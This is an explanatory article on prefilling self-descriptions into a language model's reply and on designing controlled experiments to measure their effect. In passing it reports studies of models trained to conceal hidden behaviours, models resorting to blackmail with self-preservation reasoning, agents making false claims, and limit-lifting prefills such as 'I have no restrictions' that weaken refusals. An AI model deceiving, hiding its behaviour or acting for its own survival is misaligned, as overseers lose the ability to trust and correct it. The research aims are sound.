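# Prefilled self-descriptions: testing whether what a language model is made to say about itself changes what it does

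## What prefilling is and what the experiment asks

Prefilling means writing the first words of a language model's reply and letting the model generate the rest. Software developers adopted it for convenience. Anthropic recommended it in a 2025 guide, *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, for forcing a reply into a fixed format and for keeping a character consistent in role play. Safety researchers also use it to investigate models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) included it among an automated auditor's tools because a forced opening can draw out answers that a model would otherwise avoid.

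A researcher can also use prefilling to test how much a model's description of itself affects what it does. The researcher writes a sentence such as "I am a careful assistant" into the model's own turn, sets a task, and compares the model's behavior with and without the sentence. The sentence is a counterfactual self-description, a first-person statement about the model's traits, values or limits that the model did not choose to make. If the model behaves differently with the sentence, the sentence influenced it. The experiment tries to find out how strong that influence is and whether it matters that the sentence appears to be the model's own.

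### Tokens, roles and authorship

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling program draws one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. For a context $c$ and a reply of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole reply is

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid c, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

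A language model generates each token conditioned on the tokens before it. This influence of a model's earlier words on its later ones is called self-conditioning. A prefill of $k$ tokens fixes $y_1$ to $y_k$ by hand, and the model generates from $y_{k+1}$ onwards. The formula does not distinguish prefilled tokens from tokens the model generated.

Chat models work on the same principle. The caller sends a list of messages, each with a role. The system message contains the developer's standing instructions, user messages contain what the person typed, and assistant messages contain the replies. A formatting program, the chat template, joins the messages into one string and marks where each begins and ends. The string normally ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model starts generating there. To prefill, the researcher adds words after that marker and leaves the turn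 open.

The string does not record where an assistant message came from. *Create a Message*, a reference page for Anthropic's programming interface (API), describes ordinary conversations as stateless, meaning that the caller supplies the earlier turns with each request and the model generates the next message from what it receives. If the caller rewrites an old assistant message or invents one, the string has the same form as one containing only genuine messages. The network performs the same computation on identical tokens whether the model generated them or a researcher typed them.

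A model has no record of who wrote a text, but the wording can give a large model clues. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) compared on-policy text, which the model generated itself, with off-policy text, which came from any other source. It studied post-trained models, which have had further training as assistants after the initial training on raw text. These models predicted the next token far more confidently on-policy. The entropy of their predictions, a measure of how widely probability spreads over the possible tokens, was three to four times lower. When a model's own replies were compared with other models' replies, the gap was near zero in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion.

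### One conversation, three insertions

Suppose a user writes that their disk is full and asks whether to delete a folder called "old backup". The researcher wants to know whether the reply advises looking inside the folder first. The researcher can put the description "I am a careful assistant" in three places in this conversation.

| Form | What the researcher writes | Where the model takes over |
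|---|---|---|
| Prefilled opening | "I am a careful assistant, and I would" | Mid-sentence, in the visible reply |
| Prefilled reasoning | "The user needs space. I am a careful assistant, so the first thing" | Mid-sentence, in the working-out that comes before the reply |
| Fabricated past turn | An earlier exchange in which the user asks what kind of assistant this is, and the answer reads "I am a careful assistant." | At the start of a fresh reply, after the question about the folder |

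The choice affects what a result can mean. In the first two forms, the model has to finish a sentence it did not begin, and "I am a careful assistant, and I would" does not lead naturally to "delete it at once", so some of the effect comes from grammar. A fabricated past turn is a complete assistant message that the model did not write, so the reply that follows has no unfinished sentence to continue. This makes it closer to a test of *later* behaviour. But it also adds a user message, so a proper comparison needs a control conversation with the same extra exchange and a neutral answer.

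Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, built all three forms around low-stakes choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games. Their prefilled opening was about 25 words long and stopped mid-sentence. Their prefilled reasoning also stopped partway, while leaning towards one option. For the past turn, they wrote a complete answer, followed by a fixed user message asking for one final choice. All of these insertions argued for a preference and none was a self-description, so the results are only indirect evidence on the question.

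Reasoning is the hardest thing to prefill on a closed model, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's API. According to its October 2025 documentation, Anthropic did not allow prefilling when extended thinking, Claude's separate reasoning mode, was on. When a model did not accept inserted reasoning, Wang and colleagues instead opened a block labelled as thinking inside the visible reply. They acknowledge that this is not equivalent to the model's native hidden reasoning.

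### What kind of sentence goes in

"I am careful" is a self-description because it claims a lasting trait without mentioning a particular act. "I prefer tea" is a stance on a single question. "I looked inside the folder before I deleted it" is a record of conduct, which the model can treat in later turns as something that already happened. "Look inside every folder first" is an instruction, and "It is fine to skip the checks" is a permission.

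Researchers need to distinguish inserted instructions, stances and self-descriptions because each can change behaviour in a different way. Developers train chat models to follow instructions, so a researcher learns nothing new about self-descriptions when an inserted instruction works. An inserted stance can work through consistency alone, since a model that has apparently answered "tea" only has to answer "tea" again. For a self-description such as "I am careful" to change what happens to the folder, the model has to connect a general trait to an act that the sentence never mentions.

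Many of the sentences people insert belong to more than one type. "I have no restrictions" is a self-description because it makes a claim about the model's limits. After a request the model would normally refuse, it is also a permission, since it removes the ground for refusing. At the start of a reply, it is very nearly a stance on the request, because hardly anyone writes those words and then declines. In a fabricated past turn, it suggests that the conversation has been running on those terms for some time, which makes it somewhat like a record of conduct. If the model then complies, the researcher cannot tell which of these functions caused it. "I am careful" is a much better test because it is more clearly just a self-description.

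Real examples also mix self-description with other content. The sample prefill in Anthropic's 2025 guide responds to a question about favourite colours with "As an AI assistant, I don't have a favorite color". The first words describe the speaker, and the rest answers the question. One conversation that Wang and colleagues reproduce contains an inserted assistant turn that combines a report of conduct, admitting to "all kinds of fraud", with a self-description, "completely without a conscience". Claude Opus 4.5, asked to continue, refused and disowned the earlier turns. Wang and colleagues label the case as hand-picked. It also could not show whether the model reacted to the alleged crimes or to the alleged character.

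### Two positions

One view is that a model's self-description is a surface narrative, meaning that training shaped what the model writes about itself separately from how it handles folders, sums and dangerous requests. The two may agree, but neither causes the other. If so, inserting "I am careful" should change the tone of the reply and the model's answers to questions about its character, but not what it does with the folder.

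Sheshadri and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that what a model says about itself can differ from what it does. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and then trained the models not to admit to them. The models admitted to their behaviours much less often after this, but every one still showed its behaviour more strongly than the original model without this training. Because the researchers created this gap on purpose, their result shows that it is possible, but not how common it is in models not trained to conceal anything.

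The rival position starts from the fact that a model's output depends on its whole context. Text that begins "I am a careful assistant" tends, in the writing a model learned from, to continue as a careful speaker would. G. and Lindsey trace a strong form of this idea to Janus (2022) and to Shanahan and colleagues (2023): a language model is a simulator, able to produce any of the characters latent in its training data, and the Assistant is one of them, which post-training selects. A self-description is then evidence about which character is speaking. With $s$ for the inserted sentence, $b$ for a behaviour and $k$ for a character, one can write the idea as

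$$P(b \mid c, s) = \sum_k P(k \mid c, s)\, P(b \mid k, c).$$

The prefilled sentence shifts weight among the characters the model could play, and the model's behaviour changes to match. This predicts changes in behaviour that the sentence does not mention. A model with "I am careful" in its turn should check the folder, but it should also recheck its arithmetic and ask before it sends an email. "I am reckless" should have the opposite effect, and the shift should last into later turns.

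Sheshadri and colleagues also provide evidence for this side. Half of their models learned the hidden behaviour from documents describing evaluations in which a fictitious model, PRISM-4, had behaved that way. When a system prompt told the trained model that it was PRISM-4, it behaved as described. But this took 40,000 documents and a change to the model's weights, and one sentence in a conversation has far less influence.

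The equation also shows where the positions differ. If post-training has put nearly all the weight on the default Assistant, a single sentence can barely change $P(k \mid c, s)$, and even a simulator's self-descriptions will appear to have no effect on what it does. G. and Lindsey themselves argue that post-training changes the relation between model and character, so that the Assistant is no longer just one role among many.

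A small effect is therefore hard to interpret. The description may not influence behaviour, or the model may already have been as careful as the task allowed, so that "I am careful" could not make it more careful. "I am reckless" leaves more room for change, but it conflicts with the model's training, and the model may depart from the inserted text and return to its usual behaviour, which researchers call resistance. In all eight models that Wang and colleagues tested, resistance was far more common when the inserted text opposed the model's usual preference. So the descriptions with the most room to change behaviour are likely to be the ones that models resist most. Resistance can occur without detection, which is a model's correct report that somebody inserted the text.

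Large effects are no easier to interpret. The equation assumes that the sentence affects behavior only through the choice of character, but words also directly affect the text that follows. "Careful" makes "check" more likely in almost any text, whoever is speaking. The same sentence might have had as large an effect in the user's message, so the design has to separate a text effect, due to content, from an attribution effect, due to the model's apparent authorship. The sentence may also have implied permission, so a jump in compliance after "I have no restrictions" is about the weakest evidence for the second position, however large the jump.

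### Which models can be tested

Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, can insert any text anywhere in the string. With a closed model, the developer decides which requests to accept.

Wang and colleagues tested whether prefilling works on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many developers' models. They tried 75 combinations of model and provider, covering models from 14 laboratories. Each combination received three assistant turns that stopped mid-sentence, such as "I prefer coffee because I", and passed only if it continued the sentence all three times instead of starting afresh. Twenty-three combinations passed, which Wang and colleagues count as 22 models. They then kept only the eight models with at least 327 stable preferences among 1,527 questions: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash,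 Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3.

The three Claude models in that list belong to the last generation that accepts a prefill. According to Anthropic's *Prefilling Claude's response*, the API accepts one for unretired models up to Claude 4.5 and returns an error for all others. The change came on 5 February 2026, when Opus 4.6 was released without the feature, according to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*. The one exception is that after a refusal, a caller can pass the unfinished reply to a fallback model to continue, but the text must be what the first model wrote, so a caller can't use this to insert a description. Anthropic lists end-of-life dates for two of the three models: 30 November 2026 for Sonnet 4.5 and 22 January 2027 for Opus 4.5.

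For Fable 5.1, which also rejects prefills, Anthropic advises developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead. That may work for developers who want tidy output, but it cannot replace prefilling in this experiment, because "You are careful" is an instruction from the developer, while "I am careful" is a self-description in the model's own voice.

Researchers can still fabricate past turns on newer models. Wang and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 this way, replacing earlier assistant turns in fixed conversations. Anthropic has begun to restrict this method too, because people were editing conversation histories to extract Claude's encrypted reasoning and train rival models on it, as the company explains in *Preserved thinking*. The API now checks that nothing before a block of reasoning has changed. The check covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and accounts opened since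 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. According to Anthropic's technical guide, a history with no reasoning blocks still goes through. A researcher can therefore invent an earlier turn, but has to strip the model's reasoning from whatever follows it, and should strip it from the control conversation too.

Among Claude models, true prefills are possible only on those released through late 2025, so experiments on newer ones have to use fabricated turns. Small open-weight models are the easiest to test, but results from them probably generalize least well to other models, because G. and Lindsey's larger models distinguished their own text from other models' text much more sharply than the smaller ones did.

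## How to build the experiment and what it estimates

The simplest study, which would compare models without prefilling any self-descriptions, could not show whether a model's self-description affects its work. Suppose a researcher asked a set of models to describe themselves, gave them all the same work, and found that the ones that called themselves careful made fewer mistakes. The description might still have had nothing to do with the difference.

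### Why observing is not enough

A model's self-description and its later behavior can share a cause. Training may have led the model both to write "I am careful" and to check its arithmetic. A system prompt that stresses accuracy can do the same within a single conversation. In either case, the model would still check its arithmetic if a researcher deleted the self-description.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how 12 model configurations behaved in nine evaluations and asked each model to predict its own rates, such as how often it would abandon a correct answer when a user pushed back. The predictions correlated with the models' behavior at 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation, and at 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of 0.28, so even the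 modest agreement they found need not come from a model's knowledge of itself. Fine-tuning models on records of their own behavior improved some self-predictions but also changed the behavior, so the fine-tuning was a shared cause of both changes.

A weak correlation does not rule out influence either. In two of the evaluations, the models almost always denied that they would misbehave, so their answers had little variation that could correlate with their behavior.

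The difference between observing and inserting can be written down. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever shapes both the sentence $s$ and the behaviour $b$, such as the weights or the system prompt. Then

$$P(b \mid s) = \sum_\theta P(b \mid s, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid s), \qquad P(b \mid \mathrm{do}(s)) = \sum_\theta P(b \mid s, \theta)\, P(\theta).$$

The "do" means that the researcher set the value from outside. On the left, the sentence gives information about $\theta$, so part of the association between $s$ and $b$ comes from $\theta$. On the right, the researcher chose the sentence without regard to $\theta$, so it no longer gives that information, and any remaining difference in $b$ between two inserted sentences is an effect of the sentences.

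Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so anyone watching learns where it was. A random pick gives no such information, so the chance of a prize stays at one half. But suppose a model learns from the expert's records, then picks a box without knowing where the prize is. If it conditions on its own pick as if the expert had made it, it will predict the prize with certainty, whichever box it picked.

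An inserted self-description may work because the model mistakes it for evidence about the writer. When a researcher inserts "I am careful", the sentence is an intervention and carries no information about the model. But the model conditions on it as it would on any other text, and so predicts what a careful writer would do next. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes how language models can make this mistake with their own output, treating tokens they generated earlier as evidence about states they cannot observe.

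### What insertion costs

For one model under one fixed prompt, a researcher could make a valid comparison without inserting a self-description. Because sampling is random, they could collect thousands of answers to "What kind of assistant are you?", sort them into careful and careless, and compare what the model does next. The weights and the prompt would be the same in both groups. But a trained assistant almost never calls itself careless, so the careless group would be nearly empty.

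Inserting a self-description fills this gap, but with a sentence the model would hardly ever have written. That sentence may affect the model's behavior differently from the things the model naturally writes about itself.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) measured how large the mismatch can be. Macar and colleagues added sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or a pause for thought to models' written reasoning in simulated workplace scenarios, where the models sometimes resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. The sentences were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context, and all three kinds had effects close to zero. Macar and colleagues then had the model regenerate its reasoning from the same point many times and kept the versions that happened to express the intended meaning. Those sentences had much larger effects,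 and for some targets the behaviour disappeared completely. The sentences added in the first test often read as out of place, and the models ignored or soon overwrote them.

The study by Macar and colleagues also shows how observation can mislead. Sentences about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes first, appeared in reasoning that ended in blackmail. The distribution of final decisions barely changed when the researchers resampled until that content was absent from the whole trace, though a reader would naturally have taken those sentences for the motive.

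None of those sentences was a self-description in a past turn, so the size of the gap may not carry over. Still, its direction suggests that when a handwritten "I am careful" does nothing, the reason may only be that the model did not take it up. Handwritten statements could also overstate the effect, because "I am careless" might make a model behave in ways that its own self-descriptions never would. A sensible study therefore uses both handwritten statements and statements selected from the model's own samples. With an open-weight model, it can also report how probable each inserted sentence was in its context.

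### The design in order

The folder example from the previous section makes a poor outcome measure because being careful with a folder is nearly the same as looking inside it. A bookkeeping task works better. Suppose a user asks the model what kind of assistant it is, then asks it to translate a short menu, and then gives it a receipt to enter in a table. The printed total on the receipt doesn't match the sum of the items. The user doesn't ask the model to check the receipt, and the researcher records whether it flags the mismatch.

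The researcher writes two opposed statements, such as "I am a careful assistant" and "I am a careless assistant". Because both are self-descriptions of the same form, comparing them should largely cancel the effect of simply having such a sentence in the context. A difference between the two could still come entirely from the careless statement, so the researcher also tests a neutral one, such as "I am a text-based assistant", to see which of the two is responsible.

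The experiment also needs runs with nothing added, because even a neutral sentence can change what the model does. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), adding a neutral sentence that named no action changed the model's preferred action in 9.6% of 240 unfinished passages of reasoning. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) used a similar scheme for descriptions of simulated users, comparing opposite and neutral descriptions with a baseline user on the same 134 configurations.

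Another useful check is whether the statements convey their intended meaning. Wang and colleagues had a separate model classify each inserted text, without other context, by the preference it favoured, and they dropped the items it misclassified.

The main comparison should put the self-description in a fabricated past turn, so that the model has no unfinished sentence to complete. Inserting the opening of a model's reply can also weaken its refusals, which is another reason to study a harmless task such as arithmetic on receipts. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, an added sentence had less effect the later it came in the reasoning, so the self-description should be the same distance from the receipt in every condition.

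Translating the menu separates the statement from the outcome, so an effect on the receipts has to persist through a change of subject. But the translation can carry the effect forward. If the model translates more fussily after "I am careful", the fussy translation is in its context when the receipt arrives. Letting the model write the translation therefore gives the total effect of the statement. Inserting the same translation in every conversation gives only the part of the effect that does not pass through the translation, but it adds more text the model did not write. In either case, the user's messages should be fixed. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this by replaying recorded user messages unchanged while editing the assistant's side, which excludes any effect of users adapting to what they read.

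The outcome is whether the model flags a wrong total. A careful assistant would do this, but the statement does not mention totals, receipts or checking. The outcome is also yes-or-no, which protects it from distortion by reply length. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, the four models playing the user ranked in the same order for how much they attributed mental states as for how long their messages were. A count of careful-sounding remarks would have the same weakness, since longer replies have room for more of them.

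If the outcome is instead a choice between two options, their order has to vary. Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026), in *The Quine Test*, excluded one small Llama model because reordering the options changed its choice 78% of the time.

**Scoring.** The researcher knows which total is wrong, so a short program can score most replies. If the program can't score a reply because of its wording, a person or another model judges it without seeing which statement came before it.

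### The text effect and the attribution effect

Let $Y$ be 1 if the model flags the error and 0 if it does not, and let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the careful and careless statements. The averages below run over receipts, statement pairs and repeated samples, and the researcher assigns every condition. The text effect is the difference the content makes when the conversation presents it as another assistant's words:

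$$T_u = E[Y \mid s^+, \text{quoted from another assistant}] - E[Y \mid s^-, \text{quoted from another assistant}].$$

The same contrast in the model's own past turn is

$$T_a = E[Y \mid s^+, \text{assistant's own turn}] - E[Y \mid s^-, \text{assistant's own turn}].$$

The attribution effect is $T_a - T_u$, the extra difference when the statement appears to be the model's own. If $T_a$ and $T_u$ are both large and about equal, "I am careful" works like any other text about carefulness. If $T_u$ is near zero and $T_a$ is not, the effect depends on apparent authorship. A negative attribution effect is also possible, for instance if the model counteracts a false claim in its own voice but not one in a quotation.

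The quoted version usually goes in the user's message: "Another assistant, asked the same question, answered: 'I am a careful assistant.'" Moving the sentence there from the model's own turn changes the speaker, but it also changes the sentence's position and puts it in a user message instead of an assistant message, two roles that chat models learn to treat differently. It also adds quotation marks and an introduction.

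Role and speaker can be separated by crossing them. Write $T(r, w)$ for the contrast between the careful and careless statements when they stand in a message with role $r$ and the conversation credits them to writer $w$. Then $T_a$ is $T(\text{assistant}, \text{self})$, $T_u$ is $T(\text{user}, \text{other})$, and

$$T_a - T_u = \big[T(\text{assistant}, \text{self}) - T(\text{assistant}, \text{other})\big] + \big[T(\text{assistant}, \text{other}) - T(\text{user}, \text{other})\big].$$

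The first bracket changes only the credited speaker, and the second changes only the role. The new condition, which puts another assistant's words in an assistant message, is easy to make. The user asks the model to copy out what the other assistant wrote, and the fabricated reply does so. A fourth condition puts the model's supposed words in the user's message, as in "Earlier you told me, 'I am a careful assistant.'" With all four conditions, the researcher can test whether crediting the model has the same effect in both roles.

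*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) used a similar separation to study how leniently models rate their own actions. The study independently varied whether the prompt format implied that the model had produced an action and whether the model had actually produced it. Explicitly telling the model that it was the author had little effect, while which turn contained the action mattered more. If self-descriptions behave the same way, most of a measured attribution effect could come from the role of the turn that contains the description. *From Prompts to Constructs*, a 2025 framework for psychological research on language models, discusses a study that confounded language with identity and likewise recommends crossing the two.

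A user message comes before the reply to it, so a statement quoted in the user message is slightly further from the receipt than one in the model's reply. The researcher can add neutral words to equalize the distance, or place the statements at two distances in both roles and estimate the effect of distance directly. Giving the model's own version the same frame ("I would put it this way: 'I am a careful assistant'") ensures that both versions have quotation marks.

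### Rival explanations and their controls

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Topic priming: "careful" makes words about checking more likely, whoever it describes | The same adjective applied to a bystander: "The last tenant was a careful driver" |
| Implied instruction: the statement works as a request to check, or changes what the model assumes about the job | A separate condition with an open instruction, "Be careful"; the same full description of the job in every condition |
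| Pressure to continue coherently | Complete turns, an intervening task, and some receipts with no error |
| Foreign style | Statements selected from the tested model's own samples, in matching form |
| Length | Equal word counts, and neutral text of the same length |
| Judge bias | A scoring program, or a judge who cannot see the condition, with a second judge as a check |

Topic priming is probably the most underrated item on this list. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found that irrelevant words in a prompt pull the output of 13 models towards related ideas, which they called semantic leakage. In the title example, a model prompted with the fact that a man likes yellow gives his job as school bus driver. Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested whether this could be explained as a bad guess about the man's character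 by splitting the sentence between two people. The prompt says that Henry likes koalas, and the model has to complete Michael's favourite food.

All nine models still produced completions closer to the irrelevant concept more often than chance, and four leaked more when the concept belonged to the other person. In a second experiment, the models guessed an unnamed person's gender. Saying that the person walked past a cosmetics store shifted the guesses nearly as much as saying that they shopped there. Across all the concepts tested, the shift was 73% as large when the concept was merely present in the scene. Eight of the nine models were small, and the prompts were only a sentence or two long, so the effect may be weaker in a real conversation. But without a bystander condition, an experiment can't separate the effect of a self-description from the effect of mentioning a careful driver. The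 attribution effect is safer than either $T_a$ or $T_u$ alone, because subtraction removes priming to the extent that the word primes equally strongly in both places.

Besides acting as an implied instruction, a self-description may change what the model assumes about its situation. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and changed only the price of a product. The model also assumed a different previous price, a different price for the rival product and a different number of days to expiry. Simulated demand first rose with price and then fell, while real people's demand only fell. Similarly, "I am a careful assistant" may lead a model to assume a fussy client or a tax audit, and those assumptions could account for the extra checking.

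Describing the job fully in every condition leaves the model less to assume. But Gui and Toubia warn that details spelled out in a prompt become artificially prominent, and a prompt that dwells on the accounts could make every model check everything. They prefer to tell the model what the experiment varies, which suits simulated shoppers but here would reveal that the self-description was inserted. It is more practical to ask the model, in separate runs, what is at stake and who the user is. If its answers differ between the careful and careless conditions, the researcher at least knows that the statement changed more than the model's picture of itself.

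A model can also imitate a description without doing the work it implies, so the experiment needs receipts with no error. If "I am careful" makes the model flag more totals whether or not they are wrong, it has only become more willing to report errors. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, faced a similar problem when they found that models tend to stick to an earlier answer they can see. To test whether this was just copying, they replaced the earlier answer with a wrong one in a task that only required telling odd numbers from even ones. The models changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for the original answer, so copying alone could not explain why they stuck to earlier answers.

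An unfamiliar style mainly makes a model more likely to identify text as inserted. To control for length, Li and colleagues repeated a neutral placeholder until it was as long as the reply it replaced, and Babu and colleagues used unrelated prose of the same nominal length.

Model judges require more caution because they are known to favor longer answers and answers in a particular position. The tested model should never score its own replies. Phrases such as "As a careful assistant" should be removed from replies before judging because they reveal the condition. Wang and colleagues compared their GPT-5 judge with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.917, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. High agreement suggests that random scoring errors are limited, but it doesn't rule out a bias that both judges share.

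The question of whether the model detected the prefill should come last, after the model has dealt with the receipt. Wang and colleagues found that models warned about possible prefills detected and resisted them more, so asking earlier would alter the behaviour under study.

### An invented example

Every result in this example is invented. A researcher runs 400 trials in each of four cells and measures the share of receipts on which the model flags the planted error.

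| Where the statement stands | Careful | Careless | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own past turn | 72% | 58% | $T_a$ = 14 points |
| Quoted from another assistant | 69% | 61% | $T_u$ = 8 points |

For independent trials, the standard error of a difference between two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ trials, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For the model's own turn, the standard error is 3.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 6.5 points either way (1.96 × 3.3). $T_a$ therefore lies between roughly 7.5 and 20.5 points, so the statement clearly affects the receipts. The text effect of 8 points is less certain, but its interval of about 6.6 points either way also excludes zero.

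The attribution effect is $14 - 8 = 6$ points. Noise from all four cells contributes to its standard error, which is 4.7 points, so the interval extends about 9.3 points either way, from $-3.3$ to 15.3. The experiment has not shown that it matters whose statement it is. $T_a$ is nearly twice $T_u$, but that ratio is no more certain than the difference.

The sample was too small for the question. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 6 points, the researcher needs

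$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \,\sum p(1-p)}{0.06^2} \approx 1{,}950$$

independent trials per cell, where the sum runs over the four cells. That makes about 7,800 in all. With 400 per cell, the chance of detecting it is only about 24%. And since an estimate has to exceed 9.3 points to count as significant at that size, any experiment that did succeed would overstate the true effect by more than half.

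Pairing can considerably reduce the number of receipts needed. The researcher puts the same receipts through all four cells and calculates the attribution effect for each receipt before averaging, which cancels out differences in difficulty between receipts with glaring errors and those with subtle ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains that, in comparisons between models, pairing reduces the variance when the models tend to do well on the same questions. If outcomes on the same receipt have the same correlation $\rho$ between any two cells, and the cells are about equally variable, the requirement falls to roughly $1{,}950 \times (1-\rho)$ receipts. With $\rho = 0.5$, that is 975 receipts and 3,900 runs. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, includes a simulation-based power calculation that accounts for this kind of shared difficulty.

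A correlation of 0.5 is optimistic, though. With an overall flagging rate around 65%, it requires the rates for individual receipts to have a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. Choosing only very easy and very hard receipts would raise the correlation, but a statement can have little effect on receipts the model already flags almost always or almost never. Receipts of middling difficulty are more informative, and the researcher can run each one several times. If the effect is the same on every receipt, three runs per cell reduce the number of receipts needed from 975 to 325, although the total number of runs stays at 3,900.

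Repeated runs also help the researcher avoid mistaking ordinary sampling noise for an effect of the wording, which *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns can happen with only one output per prompt. But twelve runs on one receipt are not independent trials, so the researcher should calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole receipts with all their runs, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with whole questions and their paraphrases.

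The statements need the same treatment as the receipts. Thousands of runs with "careful" and "careless" give a precise answer about two sentences. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) calls the step from there to a general claim the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, a term from psychology for treating a few chosen words as if they were all the words that matter. So the researcher writes perhaps twenty pairs, such as thorough and slapdash or precise and sloppy, and fits a mixed-effects model. For receipt $i$ and statement pair $j$,

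$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y = 1) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 S + \beta_2 A + \beta_3 S A + u_i + v_j,$$

where $S$ is 1 for the careful statement and 0 for the careless one, and $A$ is 1 in the model's own turn and 0 in the quotation. The terms $u_i$ and $v_j$ absorb differences between receipts and between pairs. The attribution effect is $\beta_3$, now in log-odds instead of percentage points.

As written, the equation assumes that every pair has the same effect. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises adding random slopes where a condition varies within items, which would let the effects of $S$ and $S A$ differ from pair to pair. If they do differ, it helps to add more pairs but not more receipts. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) also suggests comparing the mixed model's results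 with those from clustered standard errors, because a simple mixed model assumes that questions are equally alike within every group.

A researcher who tests several traits also has to correct for the number of tests. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* applied Holm's method across six characteristics. This method sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for each larger one.

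If the researcher suspects that authorship makes no difference, an interval that includes zero is not enough to show it, since the invented interval also includes 15 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests for this purpose. The researcher fixes in advance a range of effects too small to matter, and the whole 95% interval has to fall inside it. With a range of 3 points either way and a true attribution effect of exactly zero, the same 80% power would require about 10,500 independent trials per cell. The paper also uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to confirm that the method finds no difference when there is none.

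## Experiments that insert statements into the assistant's turn

Few published experiments insert a self-description and then measure what the model does. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) placed the sentence "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" at the start of the reasoning of R1-Qwen-32B, an open-weights model, and measured how the model handled sensitive requests. The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and XSTest, which includes harmless requests that only sound dangerous.

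The study also tried the sentence with "You are" in place of "I am". The researchers expected this to disrupt the reasoning, but it didn't. The model went back to the first person in its next steps.

This is weak evidence that the grammatical form of a self-description matters less than its content. But both versions appeared in the model's own reasoning and neither attributed the description to another assistant, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the text from the effect of whom it is attributed to. The sentence also reads like a system prompt with the pronoun changed, so it may have worked as an instruction to behave well. And the model continued reasoning from it with no other task in between.

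A result from a single inserted sentence may also not hold for other sentences. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) tried ten prefilled openings on each of three models that held hidden information. All ten worked well on one model, but success on the other two depended heavily on the exact opening. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used prefilled openings to get truthful answers from censored models, but the number of lies went up in one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Both papers used the openings to extract information, not to test self-descriptions, so their evidence on this point is indirect.

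Explicit instructions to be honest are a useful comparison for self-descriptions, because "I am honest" only implies the request that "Be honest" makes directly. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, found that prompts encouraging honesty were among the best ways to make deliberately dishonest models more truthful. *Trilemma* (2026) found no such benefit when honesty conflicted with an agent's task and with a duty of confidentiality. With an extra paragraph in the system prompt asking for honesty, 28 of 100 agents made false claims, compared with 30 without it. The agents ran on five recent models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. If an explicit instruction can fail in this setting, a null result there for "I am honest" would be weak evidence about self-descriptions in particular.

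*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) changed a claim about the model's identity rather than one about a trait. Models showed no preference for themselves when queried through an API, but showed a large one again once the researchers told them which model they were. However, the researchers supplied the identity as information, and nothing indicates that they wrote it in the model's own voice. They also measured which words the model associated with its name, not how it did a task.

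### Inserted preferences

The best-controlled evidence on inserted assistant text concerns preferences. Wang and colleagues chose trivial questions because nobody trains a model to defend something like indie games. If a researcher instead inserts "I want to take over the world because" and the model disavows the statement, its training against such content could explain that, whether or not it recognized the insertion.

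GPT-5 wrote 3,000 either-or questions, and 1,527 remained after the researchers removed duplicates. GPT-5 then rephrased each one in seven ways that forced a choice, such as "If you had to choose, coffee or tea?" A question counted as a stable preference only if the tested model picked the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 stable preferences and DeepSeek V3 had 346. The researchers needed at least 327 for a 95% chance of telling a true rate of 60% from one of 50%.

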